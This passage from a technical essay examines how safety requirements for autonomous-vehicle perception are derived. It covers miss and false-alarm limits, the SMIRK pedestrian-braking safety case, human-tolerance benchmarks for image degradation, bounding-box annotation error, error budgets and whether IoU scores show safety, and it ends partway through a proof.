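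To deal with this kind of variation, Salay and colleagues' safety-case template separates the conditions that affect perception, such as rain. It gives each condition its own rate of occurrence and its own limit on misperceptions, then relates errors in single frames to dangerous sequences. This would expose the low-sun case in the third row, but it would not help with differences that nobody has identified as a condition, such as a particular sign with faded paint.

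Independence is a common assumption. The fault-tree analysis in *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* (2023), for example, treats successive detection results as independent. This can greatly understate the probability of a long run of misses. In a driving scenario from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracking software loses a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. If misses were independent and occurred at a rate of 0.1, the probability of fourteen in a row would be 10⁻¹⁴. That figure is unreliable because a single lasting cause, such as glare, could produce the whole run.

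Simulations also show that the timing of misses matters. In car-following tests, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that collisions became rarer as the detection rate rose to about 75%, but not beyond that. A vehicle with a low detection rate could still avoid a collision if each gap in detection was short enough.

### Does the reply to this objection work?

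Pai acknowledges that the images form a correlated series, so the independence condition does not hold. Pai defends the binomial model on the grounds that it is used only to set the requirements. Testers must not use it to verify them, and must instead test the detector on realistic, correlated data. Pai also argues that the requirements meet the safety objective "by construction", and that the derived figures are a tolerable worst case because random behaviour lies between that of an ideal detector and that of one that always fails.

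The recall figure remains unjustified, even though setting a requirement is different from verifying it. The first of Pai's ten requirements limits the probability of failing to detect a sign to 2 in 10,000 per taxi operation. Suppose testers check that requirement directly, by recording many separate approaches to signs and counting how often the system fails to confirm a sign in time. If the detector passes, the safety case does not need the binomial model, and correlation no longer matters because the test includes its effects.

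If they check only the recall of 0.9, the all-or-nothing detector passes and one alert in ten never reaches the crew. The requirements are guaranteed to meet the objective only if the detector's misses are independent. The table shows that, for a given recall, other patterns of misses can be worse than independent ones. A recall of 0.9 is a useful development target, since a detector well below it is unlikely to be good enough, but it cannot replace the requirement on whole encounters.

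A per-image failure rate will be very tempting to use in place of a per-encounter rate, because one recorded approach supplies a dozen images but only one encounter, and showing a failure rate below 2 in 10,000 takes thousands of encounters. Pai's estimate that testing the per-image rate takes 26,393 samples assumes the samples are independent, so twelve neighbouring images could not count as twelve independent samples.

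Another of the ten requirements might have caught clusters of misses. It limits the "tolerable miss ratio" in a window to 0.187, which Pai calculates by adding one standard deviation to the average number of misses and dividing by 12. This allows at most two misses per window. But even if misses were independent and occurred at a rate of 0.1, about 11% of windows would contain more than two, so the limit cannot apply to every window. To make it testable, Pai would have to say how many windows may exceed it.

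### The missing limit on false alarms

All of these figures are for approaches where a sign is present. Pai assumes nothing else in view could be mistaken for a No Entry sign and leaves false alarms for future work, but acknowledges that leaving them out makes the requirements "more optimistic than they should be".

The omission also affects the budget. In the revised fault tree, the detector can malfunction by failing to confirm a real sign or by confirming one that is not there, and the budget of 2 in 10,000 covers both. The derivation allocates all of it to misses. Reserving half for false alarms would lower the permitted miss rate from 0.124 to about 0.111, so the requirement of 0.1 would still hold.

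The limit on false alarms would probably have to be much stricter than 0.1, because the system has far more opportunities to raise them. An aircraft that taxis for ten minutes at ten images a second collects 6,000 images, or 500 separate windows. If the detector reported a false sign in 10% of images, independently, the chance of six or more in a window would be about 5 in 10,000. Over 500 windows, that would produce roughly one false alert in every four taxi operations. Limiting false alerts to 2 in 10,000 per taxi operation would require a false-alarm rate of about 3% per image. The rate would have to be lower still if false alarms clustered, for example because the detector kept misreading the same billboard.

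Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, include both kinds of error in a similar model for road vehicles:

collision rate = (rate of misses × probability that a miss is dangerous) + (rate of false alarms × probability that a false alarm is dangerous)

Here "misses" includes other errors that make the road look safer than it is, such as overestimating the distance to the car ahead. For German motorways, they calculate that the perception error rate must be below 10⁻⁵ to keep collisions to one per million hours. They use traffic data to justify leaving false alarms out of that calculation. A false alarm would have to cause more than a second of continuous emergency braking to have noticeable consequences, and at 130 km/h a one-second alarm could cause a severe collision only if the car behind was less than 20 metres away.

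Their model also makes an independence assumption, that errors are no more likely in dangerous situations than in safe ones. Heavy rain can violate this assumption because it can both hide vehicles and lengthen braking distances. The model lets engineers reduce the problem by calculating separate rates for different driving conditions and speeds, provided they choose the right divisions.

Requiring repeated detections reduces false alarms but can make the system miss real dangers. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) gives figures for a backup brake that waits for several consecutive laser scans before it acts. In simulations of objects crossing the vehicle's path, it braked in 799 of 71,497 harmless cases (1.1%) and failed to brake in 8,387 of 34,663 cases (24%) where braking could have prevented a collision. According to the paper,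 this balance is acceptable because the main driving system should handle most crossings first, and the brake is a last resort.

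## Can targets be taken from an earlier system or from human performance?

A developer who lacks the data for such a calculation can look for an existing number. Hawkins and colleagues list three sources of risk acceptance criteria: a comparable existing system, existing standards, and the views of stakeholders such as users and domain experts. These criteria describe the risk of a whole system. A developer who borrows a recall figure or a position error for a detector also has to show that the figure has the same effect in the new system.

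An existing system is a useful benchmark if its safety record is known. If a city's bus drivers hit one pedestrian per ten million kilometres, the city could reasonably require a driverless bus on the same routes to do at least as well. A detector's recall is much harder to carry over from one vehicle to another, because its effect on safety depends on speed, braking and whatever else can stop the vehicle.

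Standards also leave engineers to work out most of a detection requirement themselves. The aviation limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour carries authority, but Pai still needed a fault tree, a flight length and a sign count to derive a recall from it. Expert opinion can fill such gaps. According to Hawkins and colleagues, it may rest on vehicle dynamics, law, personal experience or lessons from the failures of similar systems. A reviewer cannot recheck personal experience the way they can recheck a braking calculation.

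### An emergency brake with borrowed requirements

SMIRK is an experimental emergency braking system that detects pedestrians. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) set out the complete safety case for its learned component and released the code and images. They describe it as the first full application of AMLAS by people who did not write the method. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, on single-lane country roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. RISE, the Swedish research institute that hosts the code, warns against using it in a real vehicle.

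A radar tracks objects ahead and estimates the time to collision, assuming the car and the object keep their speed and direction. When this time falls below four seconds, a YOLOv5 detector checks the latest camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, part of what the developers call a safety cage, compares the detected object with the training images and rejects it if it differs too much from them. If the object passes this check and satisfies a few simple rules, the car brakes at full power.

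SMIRK's developers identified two hazards. The system could miss a pedestrian, or it could brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which they call ghost braking. They rate a missed pedestrian as more severe but also highly controllable, because the driver can still brake. Ghost braking can also be fatal, and the driver cannot counteract it. The driver is a weaker safeguard against missed pedestrians than the controllability rating suggests, because emergency braking matters most when the driver has not reacted.

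The four-second trigger comes from an earlier pedestrian detection system whose architecture SMIRK follows. Borg and colleagues confirmed the value during a research visit and checked it against braking distances at different speeds. In a rough calculation, a car travelling at 70 km/h covers 78 metres in four seconds and needs 27 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 m/s². The trigger is therefore early enough for a pedestrian standing in the road. It may, however, be too early, because SMIRK is supposed to brake only if a collision is imminent, and a car that brakes fully at 78 metres stops about 50 metres short of the pedestrian.

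### Where the six numbers came from

SMIRK's six performance requirements apply once the radar has raised the alarm.

| Requirement | Source of the number | Test result, with the safety cage |
|---|---|---|
| Identify pedestrians within 80 m with an accuracy of 93% | An example in the AMLAS guidance | 94.4% |
| Miss no more than 7% within 50 m | Inspired by an earlier study by members of the same group | 3.2% |
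| Raise no more than 0.1 false alarms per 100 images within 80 m | The same earlier study | 0.015 |
| In 99% of five-image sequences, miss no pedestrian within 80 m in more than one image | Adapted from the crossing study | 97.7% |
| Place pedestrians within 80 m to within 50 cm | The crossing study | Largest error 12.8 cm |
| Process at least 10 images a second | The developers' own reasoning about braking distance | Slowest image took 51.6 ms, or 19 a second |

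The 93% figure has the weakest origin. Hawkins and colleagues use it to illustrate a performance requirement, give no derivation, and say that their examples are only for clarification. Borg and colleagues say that they validated the figure empirically, in a feasibility analysis and later in system tests. Such tests can show that a detector reaches 93%, but not that 93% is enough to protect pedestrians.

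In the crossing study, one miss in five images was tolerable partly because the next component ignored changes that lasted for a single image. SMIRK's developers describe no such step. SMIRK also processes 10 images a second instead of 30, so the car can travel farther between images, up to 1.9 metres.

SMIRK's safety cage also keeps rejecting an object once it has rejected it as unfamiliar, whatever later images contain. One wrong rejection of a pedestrian can therefore prevent SMIRK from braking for the whole encounter, although it would count as only one tolerable miss under the requirement.

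It is also unclear what the 50 cm limit protects against. In the crossing study, a position error could put a pedestrian outside the zone in which the car had to stop, but SMIRK's braking decision uses the radar's estimate of the time to collision and a yes-or-no output from the camera. The detector's largest error was about a quarter of the limit, so the requirement was easy to meet.

Borg and colleagues give a reason specific to SMIRK for the minimum of 10 images a second. They argue that faster processing would hardly shorten the total braking distance, since even instant processing would save at most 1.9 metres at 70 km/h. The hazard analysis also gives some support for a stricter limit on false alarms than on misses, because the driver can't counteract ghost braking, but it does not explain why the limits should be 0.1% and 7%.

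Borg and colleagues acknowledge that they borrowed SMIRK's targets from the crossing study, and say that this lets researchers compare SMIRK with previous work. That is a good reason for a research prototype, but a manufacturer would need a different one, because the crossing study was itself a worked example and no record of safe operation supports its numbers.

### Do the requirements agree with each other?

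Numbers from different sources may not fit together. If the detector misses a pedestrian in a share p of images, and the misses are independent, the probability of at most one miss in five images is:

P(at most one miss) = (1 − p)⁵ + 5p(1 − p)⁴

At the permitted miss rate of 7%, this gives 95.8%, but SMIRK's developers want 99%. To reach 99%, the miss rate would have to be about 3.3%, less than half the permitted rate. If misses came in long runs, it would have to be about 1%. A detector with a 7% miss rate could meet the sequence requirement only if its misses were spread more evenly than they would be by chance.

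This comparison is not exact, because the 7% limit covers pedestrians within 50 metres and the sequence requirement covers those within 80. But the accuracy requirement also extends to 80 metres, and the testers measured it as the share of images with a correct detection. Measured that way, 93% accuracy permits roughly the same 7% of misses, so it is looser than the sequence requirement over the same distance. The three requirements don't contradict each other, since a good enough detector can meet them all. However, the two looser ones add little to the third, and a developer who tested only those two could accept a detector that fails it.

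### What the tests found

Engineers who had not developed the model tested it on 208,884 simulated images. The detector alone missed only 0.18% of pedestrians within 50 metres, but it raised too many false alarms. The developers had set its confidence threshold to keep the false-alarm rate within the 0.1% limit on the development images, but the rate was 0.42% on the first test set and 0.21% on the final verification set.

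The developers did not relax the limit. With the safety cage switched on, the false-positive rate on the verification set fell to 0.015%, because the cage rejected all the cubes and pyramids that stood in for harmless objects. It also rejected real pedestrians, and misses within 50 metres rose from 0.18% to 3.2%. The cage was unreliable at close range during development, so the developers disabled it for objects less than 10 metres away.

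The false-alarm limit is looser than it looks because the testers divided by all images within 80 metres, and about 96% of those contained a pedestrian. Ghost braking can happen only when the object ahead is not a pedestrian. A rate of 0.1% over all 158,066 images would allow 158 false alarms, which is 2.7% of the roughly 5,900 images without a pedestrian.

SMIRK did not meet the sequence requirement as written. The requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences, and the measured rate with the safety cage was 2.3%. In their results, Borg and colleagues compare this rate with a limit of 3%, without explaining the change, and conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements.

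The same result shows that the misses were not independent. With the cage on, the component missed about 2% of pedestrians within 80 metres. If misses at that rate were independent, about 0.37% of sequences would contain two or more, but the testers measured six times that.

SMIRK also exceeded the 7% miss-rate limit for one type of pedestrian, which the overall miss rate does not show. The verification images show a businesswoman, a boy and a male construction worker in roughly equal numbers. The safety cage caused 2,762 additional misses, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them were of the construction worker. There were about 29,000 images of each pedestrian at that range, so SMIRK missed the worker in about 9% of them. The training images showed a casually dressed man, a woman in business casual clothes and a businessman, so the cage may have rejected the worker's clothing as unfamiliar.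 Borg and colleagues identify children as the most troublesome group and calculate a miss rate of 0.81% for them, but give no rate for the worker.

In simulated tests of the complete system, SMIRK started to brake in all 25 encounters with a pedestrian, including four with the construction worker, and avoided a collision in 23 of them. It did not brake for any of the simple shapes in 13 further scenarios. The results held when the testers randomly varied the scenarios by up to 10%.

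In one of the two collisions, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards the car, which was travelling at 16 m/s and hit the pedestrian at 15.99 m/s. Full braking from the start would have slowed the car by several metres per second before impact, so either the radar's alarm or the brakes probably came late. The testers recorded no delay between the alarm and the braking command, but that measurement cannot detect a late alarm. The scenario still met the test criterion, which only required SMIRK to start braking.

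Borg and colleagues warn that the simulator offers very little variety in objects other than pedestrians. Apart from moving clouds, a scene contains only what a developer has put there. Even a perfect score on false alarms would therefore be weak evidence of how the system would perform on a real country road. Anyone who borrowed SMIRK's limits in turn would first have to ask whether SMIRK had met them, and under what conditions.

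### How much image degradation do people tolerate?

Human performance is another possible benchmark, and a natural one when a machine takes over a human task. Hawkins and colleagues point out that society has largely left qualified people, such as drivers and doctors, to judge what risk is acceptable. When a machine takes over, developers have to set the thresholds in advance. For a cancer-screening model, the guidance suggests setting the required rates of correct and false diagnoses taking into account what human experts achieve and how closely clinicians check the results.

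For machine vision, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, turn this idea into a requirement that software can check. If a change to an image, such as frost or blur, does not affect people's answers, it should not affect the model's. To apply this, they needed a scale for the size of a change and an experiment to find where on that scale people start to make more mistakes.

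Their scale uses visual information fidelity (VIF), an existing measure of how much of an image's visual quality survives a change:

visual change = 1 − VIF

A value of 0 means that the change is invisible or improves the image, and values near 1 mean severe degradation. The scale allows comparison between different kinds of change and accounts for the starting image. For example, brightening may help people see a car in a dark photograph but hides it in an overexposed one.

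Hu and colleagues used a checklist of hazards in computer vision to choose eight kinds of image change: frost, brightness, contrast, defocus blur, colour shifts, colour jitter, compression and random noise. About 2,000 people recruited online then looked at photographs for 200 milliseconds each and decided whether they showed a car. No participant saw two versions of the same photograph. For each kind of change, the researchers used 1,000 pairs of original and altered images and collected five answers per image, for a total of 80,000 answers.

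They sorted the pairs by visual change and used a statistical test to find where accuracy fell significantly below accuracy on the originals. For frost, this happened at 0.84. The requirement is then:

accuracy on images with a visual change of up to 0.84 ≥ accuracy on the original images

A companion requirement, consistency, is that the model should give the same answer before and after the change, whether or not the answer is right. Testers can therefore check consistency without labels. For frost, the limit is 0.91.

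People tolerated defocus blur up to 0.98 but colour jitter only up to 0.48. The limits also depended on the photographs. On a second set with much lower resolution, they fell from 0.84 to 0.61 for frost and from 0.94 to 0.60 for compression. Hu and colleagues conclude that a threshold is valid only for images of the kind tested, so a carmaker would have to repeat the experiment with pictures from its own cameras.

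The requirement also depends on the number of answers collected. A small drop in accuracy is harder to detect with fewer answers, so in a smaller experiment people would tend to appear to tolerate more, and the resulting requirement for the model would be stricter.

### What a human benchmark leaves open

Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers from 2022 or earlier, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. Their accuracy dropped by about 0.1 to 8 percentage points. Because of the uncertainty in the estimates, even a model that lost no accuracy would usually have failed. ResNet50, for example, classified 99.5% of the original images correctly and lost 0.45 points when the researchers added noise. To pass, it would have needed to score about one point higher on the noisy images than on the originals, which would put it above 100%.

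The requirement is also relative, since it compares a model's performance on altered images with its performance on the originals. In an illustration with three photographs, ResNet50 recognises the car in one of the originals and in a third of the brightened versions, so it passes with an accuracy of 33%. Human tolerance therefore determines the range of conditions in which a model has to maintain its performance, but the required level of performance has to come from elsewhere, such as a calculation that starts from the hazard.

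It also matters which human ability the experiment measures. Participants saw one still image for a fifth of a second, a limit Hu and colleagues chose to make the comparison with machines fair. An attentive driver can look for longer and use movement, and would probably recognise a car through heavier frost. A driver glancing up from a phone might do worse. Participants also judged only whether an image showed a car. The researchers expect the method to extend to object detection but had not tried it, and they would also have to measure how well people can locate an object.

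People and neural networks fail in different ways. ResNet50, for example, failed to recognise cars in several altered photographs that people find easy. Hu and colleagues accept that human performance may seem too hard for models to match, but they keep it as the standard and suggest that training on altered images might close the gap. Keeping it is the right choice for safety, because errors typical of neural networks are as dangerous to pedestrians as any others, and comparing models with people is a good way to find them.

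The difference causes more trouble when testers decide what to test. The eight changes alter the image but not its content, so testing with them would not reveal that a system fails to recognise someone in unfamiliar clothes. A person would easily have recognised SMIRK's construction worker, and an experiment on frost and blur would have given the developers no reason to look for that failure.

The requirement does not apply to the model beyond the limit of human tolerance. Drivers are expected to slow down or stop when they can no longer see well, so a self-driving car needs a separate requirement to recognise such conditions and do the same.

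## How large may a bounding box be, and how far may it be off?

Even when a detector finds a pedestrian, its bounding box may be too small or too large, so requirements need to limit both errors. A box that is too small may leave an arm or a leg in space that the planning software treats as free. One that is too large marks free space as occupied, and the car may brake for no reason. Feifel (2025) points out in *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks* that sudden braking for a false detection endangers other road users.

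### Two size rules for the labels

The crossing study by Gauerhof and colleagues requires each bounding box to contain the whole pedestrian and to be no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that does. These rules are among the study's data requirements, so they apply to the boxes that annotators draw, although their wording, "all bounding boxes produced", sounds like the detector's output.

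The first rule prevents a short label from hiding a detector's error. Suppose a pedestrian stretches an arm towards the road and the annotator leaves out the last 40 cm. If the detector's box ends 30 cm short of the label on that side, testers record a 30 cm error, which is within the study's 50 cm limit on position, although the box ends 70 cm short of the person's hand.

Annotators could satisfy that rule by drawing huge boxes around everyone, so the second rule sets a maximum. Gauerhof and colleagues expect that very large boxes would make the system unusable, because they mark free space as containing a pedestrian. This is a good reason to have a maximum, but they give no reason for choosing 10% over 5% or 20%.

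Neither rule limits the size of the detector's own boxes. If testers measure position at the centre of the box, a detector could draw a box half as wide as the person, centre it exactly and score zero error. Comparing the edges of the two boxes on the side nearest the road would expose the mistake. Developers can also enlarge the detector's boxes before the planning software uses them.

### What 10% means in metres

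The pinhole model, the simplest description of a camera, relates an object's real size to its size in the image:

size in pixels = focal length in pixels × real size ÷ distance

The example 50-degree camera from earlier has a focal length of about 1,370 pixels. At 50 metres, each pixel spans 3.6 cm, so a person 1.7 metres tall and 0.5 metres wide covers about 47 by 14 pixels.

A box that is 10% too wide is then off by 1.4 pixels, or 5 cm, which is only a tenth of the 50 cm position limit. The error is 5 cm at any distance, because the box and the person shrink together in the image.

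Height matters much more if the software infers distance from it. A box that is 10% too tall makes a person at 50 metres appear about 4.5 metres too near. Someone standing four metres beyond the crossing would appear level with it, and the car might stop for them unnecessarily.

A box that is too short is more dangerous. Suppose a car needs 25 metres to stop from 60 km/h and brakes at the last possible moment. If the box stays 10% too short throughout the approach, the car starts braking 22.5 metres from the pedestrian and reaches them at 19 km/h.

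Researchers estimate distance this way. *Addressing Training Bias via Automated Image Annotation* (2018) estimated distances to pedestrians in an existing dataset by assuming they were 1.76 metres tall. Feifel's evaluation method also originally used pixel height, before a student extended it with depth data. Assuming the wrong height can cause a larger error than the box does. A child 1.2 metres tall at 50 metres looks the same size as a 1.76-metre adult at 73 metres.

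The crossing study's car has a stereo camera, which calculates distance from how far an object shifts between the views from its two lenses, so an error in box height does not translate directly into an error in distance. Stereo measurements have their own errors. If the lenses were 12 cm apart, again an illustrative figure, a person at 50 metres would shift by only 3.3 pixels, and an error of a quarter of a pixel would change the calculated distance by about four metres. The box still matters if the software uses it to select which pixels to measure, since an oversized box takes in more of the background.

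The table applies the pinhole model at three distances. The last two columns show how many pixels of error would use up the whole 50 cm limit.

| Distance | Person's height in the image | Box 10% too wide | Box 10% too tall, distance inferred from height | 50 cm sideways | 50 cm of distance, inferred from height |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 233 pixels | 5 cm | 0.9 m too near | 69 pixels | 12 pixels |
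| 25 m | 93 pixels | 5 cm | 2.3 m too near | 27 pixels | 2 pixels |
| 50 m | 47 pixels | 5 cm | 4.5 m too near | 14 pixels | Half a pixel |

A percentage tolerance on a bounding box and a tolerance in metres are different requirements, and converting one to the other requires knowing the sensor and the distance. Gauerhof and colleagues require a position within 50 cm of the true one but don't specify a direction. At 50 metres, a detector could easily meet that limit across the road but miss it by metres along the road. A safety case needs a separate limit for each direction, along with the distance at which it applies.

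### Where does a person end?

Annotators need a rule for what belongs inside a box, and the rule differs between datasets. The rule in *MOTChallenge* (2020), a benchmark for tracking people in video, is similar to the crossing study's. The box must contain every pixel of the person and be as tight as possible, so it widens and narrows with each stride as someone walks past the camera.

For *CityPersons* (2017), annotators instead drew a line from the top of the head to a point between the feet, and software added a box 0.41 times as wide as it is tall. A person 1.7 metres tall gets a box 70 cm wide in any pose. That is 40% too wide for someone standing who measures 50 cm across, and it cuts 20 cm off someone in full stride who measures 90 cm. This labelling method can therefore break either of the crossing study's rules, depending on the pose. CityPersons uses the fixed shape because detectors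 learn better from well-aligned examples, which suggests that developers may need one set of boxes for training and another for safety tests.

The crossing study does not specify whether "the entirety of the pedestrian" includes parts that the camera cannot see. MOTChallenge's annotators estimate how far the hidden parts extend from clues such as shadows, expected size and neighbouring frames. CityPersons supplies a second box around only the visible part. If a parked car hid the lower half of a person at 50 metres, software that inferred distance from the height of the visible box would place the person at 100 metres.

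### How closely do annotators agree?

Annotators who follow the same rule still draw different boxes. *Extreme clicking for efficient object annotation* (2017) compared two sets of expert labels for PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, and found a mean intersection over union (IoU) of 88%. Moving each of a box's four coordinates by 4 pixels gave the same IoU.

The 4-pixel figure does not apply to a distant pedestrian, because the objects in PASCAL photographs are generally larger. If an annotator moved every edge of a 47-by-14-pixel box outwards by 4 pixels, the IoU would fall to 54%. To keep it at 88%, the annotator would have to place every edge to within about 0.7 pixels.

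Annotators' errors probably don't shrink in proportion to the size of the object. *Narrowing the Gap* (2022) modelled them as if they did, after annotators had relabelled up to 12,000 images under deliberately loose instructions. If the model held exactly, small and large objects of the same shape would have the same average IoU. But in *ChildGaze* (2026), a dataset of children's behaviour, two annotators reached a mean IoU of 0.89 on children's faces and only 0.66 to 0.69 on their hands. More than a third of the pairs of boxes around children's hands had an IoU below 0.5. Size may not be the only cause, since hands also change shape, and the same annotators scored 0.84 to 0.87 on adults' hands.

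Even careful annotators may not meet both of the crossing study's rules at 50 metres. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018) gives a realistic standard of care. Its annotators were asked to place each side of a box to within two pixels, and a separate team checked the results. At 50 metres, two pixels are about 7 cm. If both sides are two pixels too far out, the box is 4 pixels, or 29%, too wide, while the 10% rule allows only 1.4 pixels.

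The containment rule makes the problem worse, because annotators who aim for the true edge will sometimes cut into the person. To be sure of including the whole person, they would have to aim two pixels outside the edge, and the box could then be up to 8 pixels too wide. That stays within 10% only if the person is at least 80 pixels wide, which with this lens means closer than about 9 metres. Annotators who are accurate to two pixels therefore cannot guarantee that a box meets both rules at the distance required in the study. A camera with a longer lens or a higher resolution would help, as would a size limit that always allowed a minimum number of extra pixels.

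Widely used driving datasets contain many poorly placed boxes. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had annotators relabel several of these datasets and found that 18.1% of the original labels in KITTI and 3.8% in Cityscapes were misaligned. The shares fell to 5.5% and 2.1% when they counted only objects at least 40 pixels tall whose class the new annotators largely agreed on. Many of the misaligned boxes are therefore on small or ambiguous objects, although a pedestrian at 50 metres would still just reach the 40-pixel minimum.

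A detector can be more accurate than the labels used to test it. Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention*, carefully relabelled a set of KITTI images and used their own boxes as the reference. Against this reference, the original labels had a mean IoU of 84.7% and a detector's boxes had 86.9%. Testing that detector against the original labels would therefore have counted some of the labels' errors as the detector's. Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues (2021), in *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics*, note more generally that a reference only approximates a truth that is usually unknown.

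Human review improves the boxes only slightly. In the experiment by Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues, 120 participants reviewed and corrected the detector's boxes. They reached 88.3% with an ordinary interface and 89.0% with one that coloured the edges with high uncertainty. Without the colours, reviewers were more likely to change boxes with low uncertainty than those with high uncertainty. A safety case that cites a second check of the labels should therefore show that the check finds the worst boxes.

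Training annotators makes a larger difference. In the extreme-clicking experiment, people marked an object's top, bottom, leftmost and rightmost points instead of drawing a box. A qualification test raised the mean IoU of their boxes from 75.4% to 85.7%, and hidden test images in each batch raised it to 87.1%.

Agreement by day is also weak evidence of agreement at night. For *A Dataset for Provident Vehicle Detection at Night* (2021), seven experts drew boxes around the same two objects throughout one scene, but did so inconsistently. They disagreed more about the directly visible vehicle than about the reflected light from another, probably because glare around the visible vehicle led them to draw boxes of very different sizes. An operational design domain that includes night driving needs a separate measurement of label error at night.

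### Labels that are metres out

Annotators can also label objects in three dimensions, using a laser scanner's point cloud, which gives positions in metres. This avoids the conversion from pixels but introduces a timing error. A rotating scanner takes about 100 milliseconds per sweep, and all the boxes for that sweep carry a single time stamp. An annotator who fits a box tightly around the points may be marking where the object was several hundredths of a second before or after that time stamp. A car moving at 30 m/s travels three metres during one sweep.

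Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving*, estimated the size of this error. They took ten driving sequences from each of three datasets and moved the boxes to match both the timing of the laser points and a physically possible path. The original boxes were up to 2.5 metres from the corrected positions. Three standard deviations of the error was 1.36 to 2.54 metres along the direction of travel and 0.55 to 1.19 metres sideways.

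These figures cover only objects moving at 3 m/s or more, and one of the three sets consisted of the sequences with the fastest traffic. They apply to cars and cyclists, and perhaps to runners, but not to people walking at 1.4 m/s, who move only 14 cm during a sweep.

Errors of this size can change whether a detector passes. Justo Miro and colleagues added random errors with the measured spread to the test labels of the Argoverse 2 dataset and scored the same detector again. Its average position error rose from 46 cm to 65 cm. If the limit on the average were 50 cm, the detector would have passed with the original labels and failed with the altered ones.

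The original errors were also systematic. The boxes tended to be ahead of the objects in the Argoverse 2 sequences and behind them in the other two datasets. A detector trained on such labels could learn the same offset, and a test against labels with the same fault would not reveal it.

Misplaced labels can do even more damage in training. In a simulation for *Addressing Training Bias via Automated Image Annotation*, labels based on wireless positioning with a median error of 1.32 metres raised a pedestrian detector's miss rate from 17.3% to more than 70%. The paper found that misplaced boxes did much more harm than boxes of the wrong size.

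### A position limit from an error budget

Engineers can calculate a position limit instead of choosing one by judgement. They start with the clearance in the planning software and subtract every other source of error, and the remainder is the error allowed for the detector. For example, consider sideways errors at 50 metres. Suppose the planning software stops the vehicle for anyone reported within one metre of the roadway. If someone about to step off the kerb is reported farther away than that, the vehicle may not stop for them.

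| Item | Distance | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Planner clearance | 100 cm | Stops for anyone reported within 1 m of the roadway |
| Latency | −56 cm | A person walks at 1.4 m/s during 0.4 s of processing |
| Tracking error | −10 cm | Assumed |
| Calibration error | −9 cm | Camera points 0.1 degrees off |
| Label error | −7 cm | Two pixels |
| Left for the detector | 18 cm | About 5 pixels |

The processing time comes from Feifel's calculation of braking distances and has the largest effect on the result. With these values, the crossing study's limit of 50 cm would be far too loose. If processing took 0.1 seconds, the person would walk only 14 cm in that time, the detector's share would grow to 60 cm, and a limit of 50 cm would be acceptable. Software that predicts where the person is heading could also compensate for part of the person's movement during processing, but the budget would then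 need an allowance for wrong predictions.

Plain subtraction assumes that all the errors are at their worst and add up in the same direction. Engineers often combine independent errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives a smaller total. If they combined tracking, calibration, label and detector errors this way, the detector could be allowed an error of about 41 cm. They would still have to subtract the latency error in full, because latency always makes a person walking towards the road appear farther from it than the person is. They would also need evidence that the other errors are independent.

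The error budget along the road starts from the braking margin. Feifel's braking formula includes two metres listed simply as "added distance". If the software inferred distance from box height, a box 10% too short would make a pedestrian only 18 metres away seem two metres farther, leaving none of that margin for other errors.

Hand-drawn labels may not be accurate enough to verify the 18 cm limit. The limit corresponds to 5 pixels, and two annotators who each stay within 2 pixels of the true edge can differ by 4. Averaging several annotators' boxes would reduce random errors, but not errors they all make, such as leaving out hands. On a test track, developers could instead use surveying equipment to measure the position of a pedestrian or dummy, and compare the detector's output with that measurement.

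## Does a high overlap score show that a detection is safe?

An error budget like the one above limits a detector's error in centimetres. Developers usually score boxes by IoU, which has no units and treats every side of an object alike. A safety case that cites an IoU score therefore has to show what the score means for the space around a person.

### A higher score and a worse box

Suppose a pedestrian is 50 cm wide and has a label 40 pixels wide and 100 pixels high. One detector draws a box 28 pixels wide and 100 high, starting at the label's left edge. The IoU is 2,800 / 4,000 = 0.7, and the rightmost 15 cm of the pedestrian is outside the box. Another detector draws a box 60 pixels wide and 140 high that contains the whole label. Its IoU is 4,000 / 8,400 = 0.48. With the usual threshold of 0.5, testers would count the first box as correct and the second as both a miss and a false alarm.

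*Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (Cheng, Schuster and Burton, 2021) uses a similar pair of boxes to argue that IoU has no direct correlation with safety. The paper assumes that the planning software keeps the car out of every predicted box, treats everything outside the boxes as free road and adds no margin of its own. A car with such software could hit the pedestrian in the first box but not the one in the second. The paper therefore proposes calling a detection safe only if the predicted box contains the whole label.

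Detectors often fall short of this, so Cheng and colleagues add a step that enlarges every box before the planning software receives it. They measure how much wider and taller each box in the training images would have to be to cover its label, then use the largest values as the enlargement factors. In their illustration, these are 1.9 for width and 1.2 for height. The method protects people on the road only if no box there needs more enlargement than these factors provide.

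### A factor that always covers the label

Schuster, Seferis and colleagues (2022), in *Unaligned but Safe*, avoid that assumption. They prove that if a predicted box has an IoU of at least a with its label, scaling the box about its centre by the following factor always covers the label:

k = (2 − a) / a

Call the label G, the predicted box P and their overlap I. All three are upright rectangles. The proof has four steps.

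1. The overlap fills at least a share a of the label. IoU is the area of I divided by the area that P and G cover together, and that combined area is at least as large as G. So area(I) / area(G) ≥ a.
2. The overlap also spans at least a share a of the label's width. Let s be the share of the width that it spans and t the share of the height, so that s × t ≥ a. Since t cannot exceed 1, s must be at least a. The same reasoning applies to the height.
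3. Scaling I by k covers G. The hardest case is an overlap that touches one edge of the label, because the whole missing part is then on the other side. If the label has a width of 1, half the width of I must grow from s/2 to s/2 + (1 − s), which is a factor of (2 − s) / s. This factor is largest when s is smallest, at s = a.
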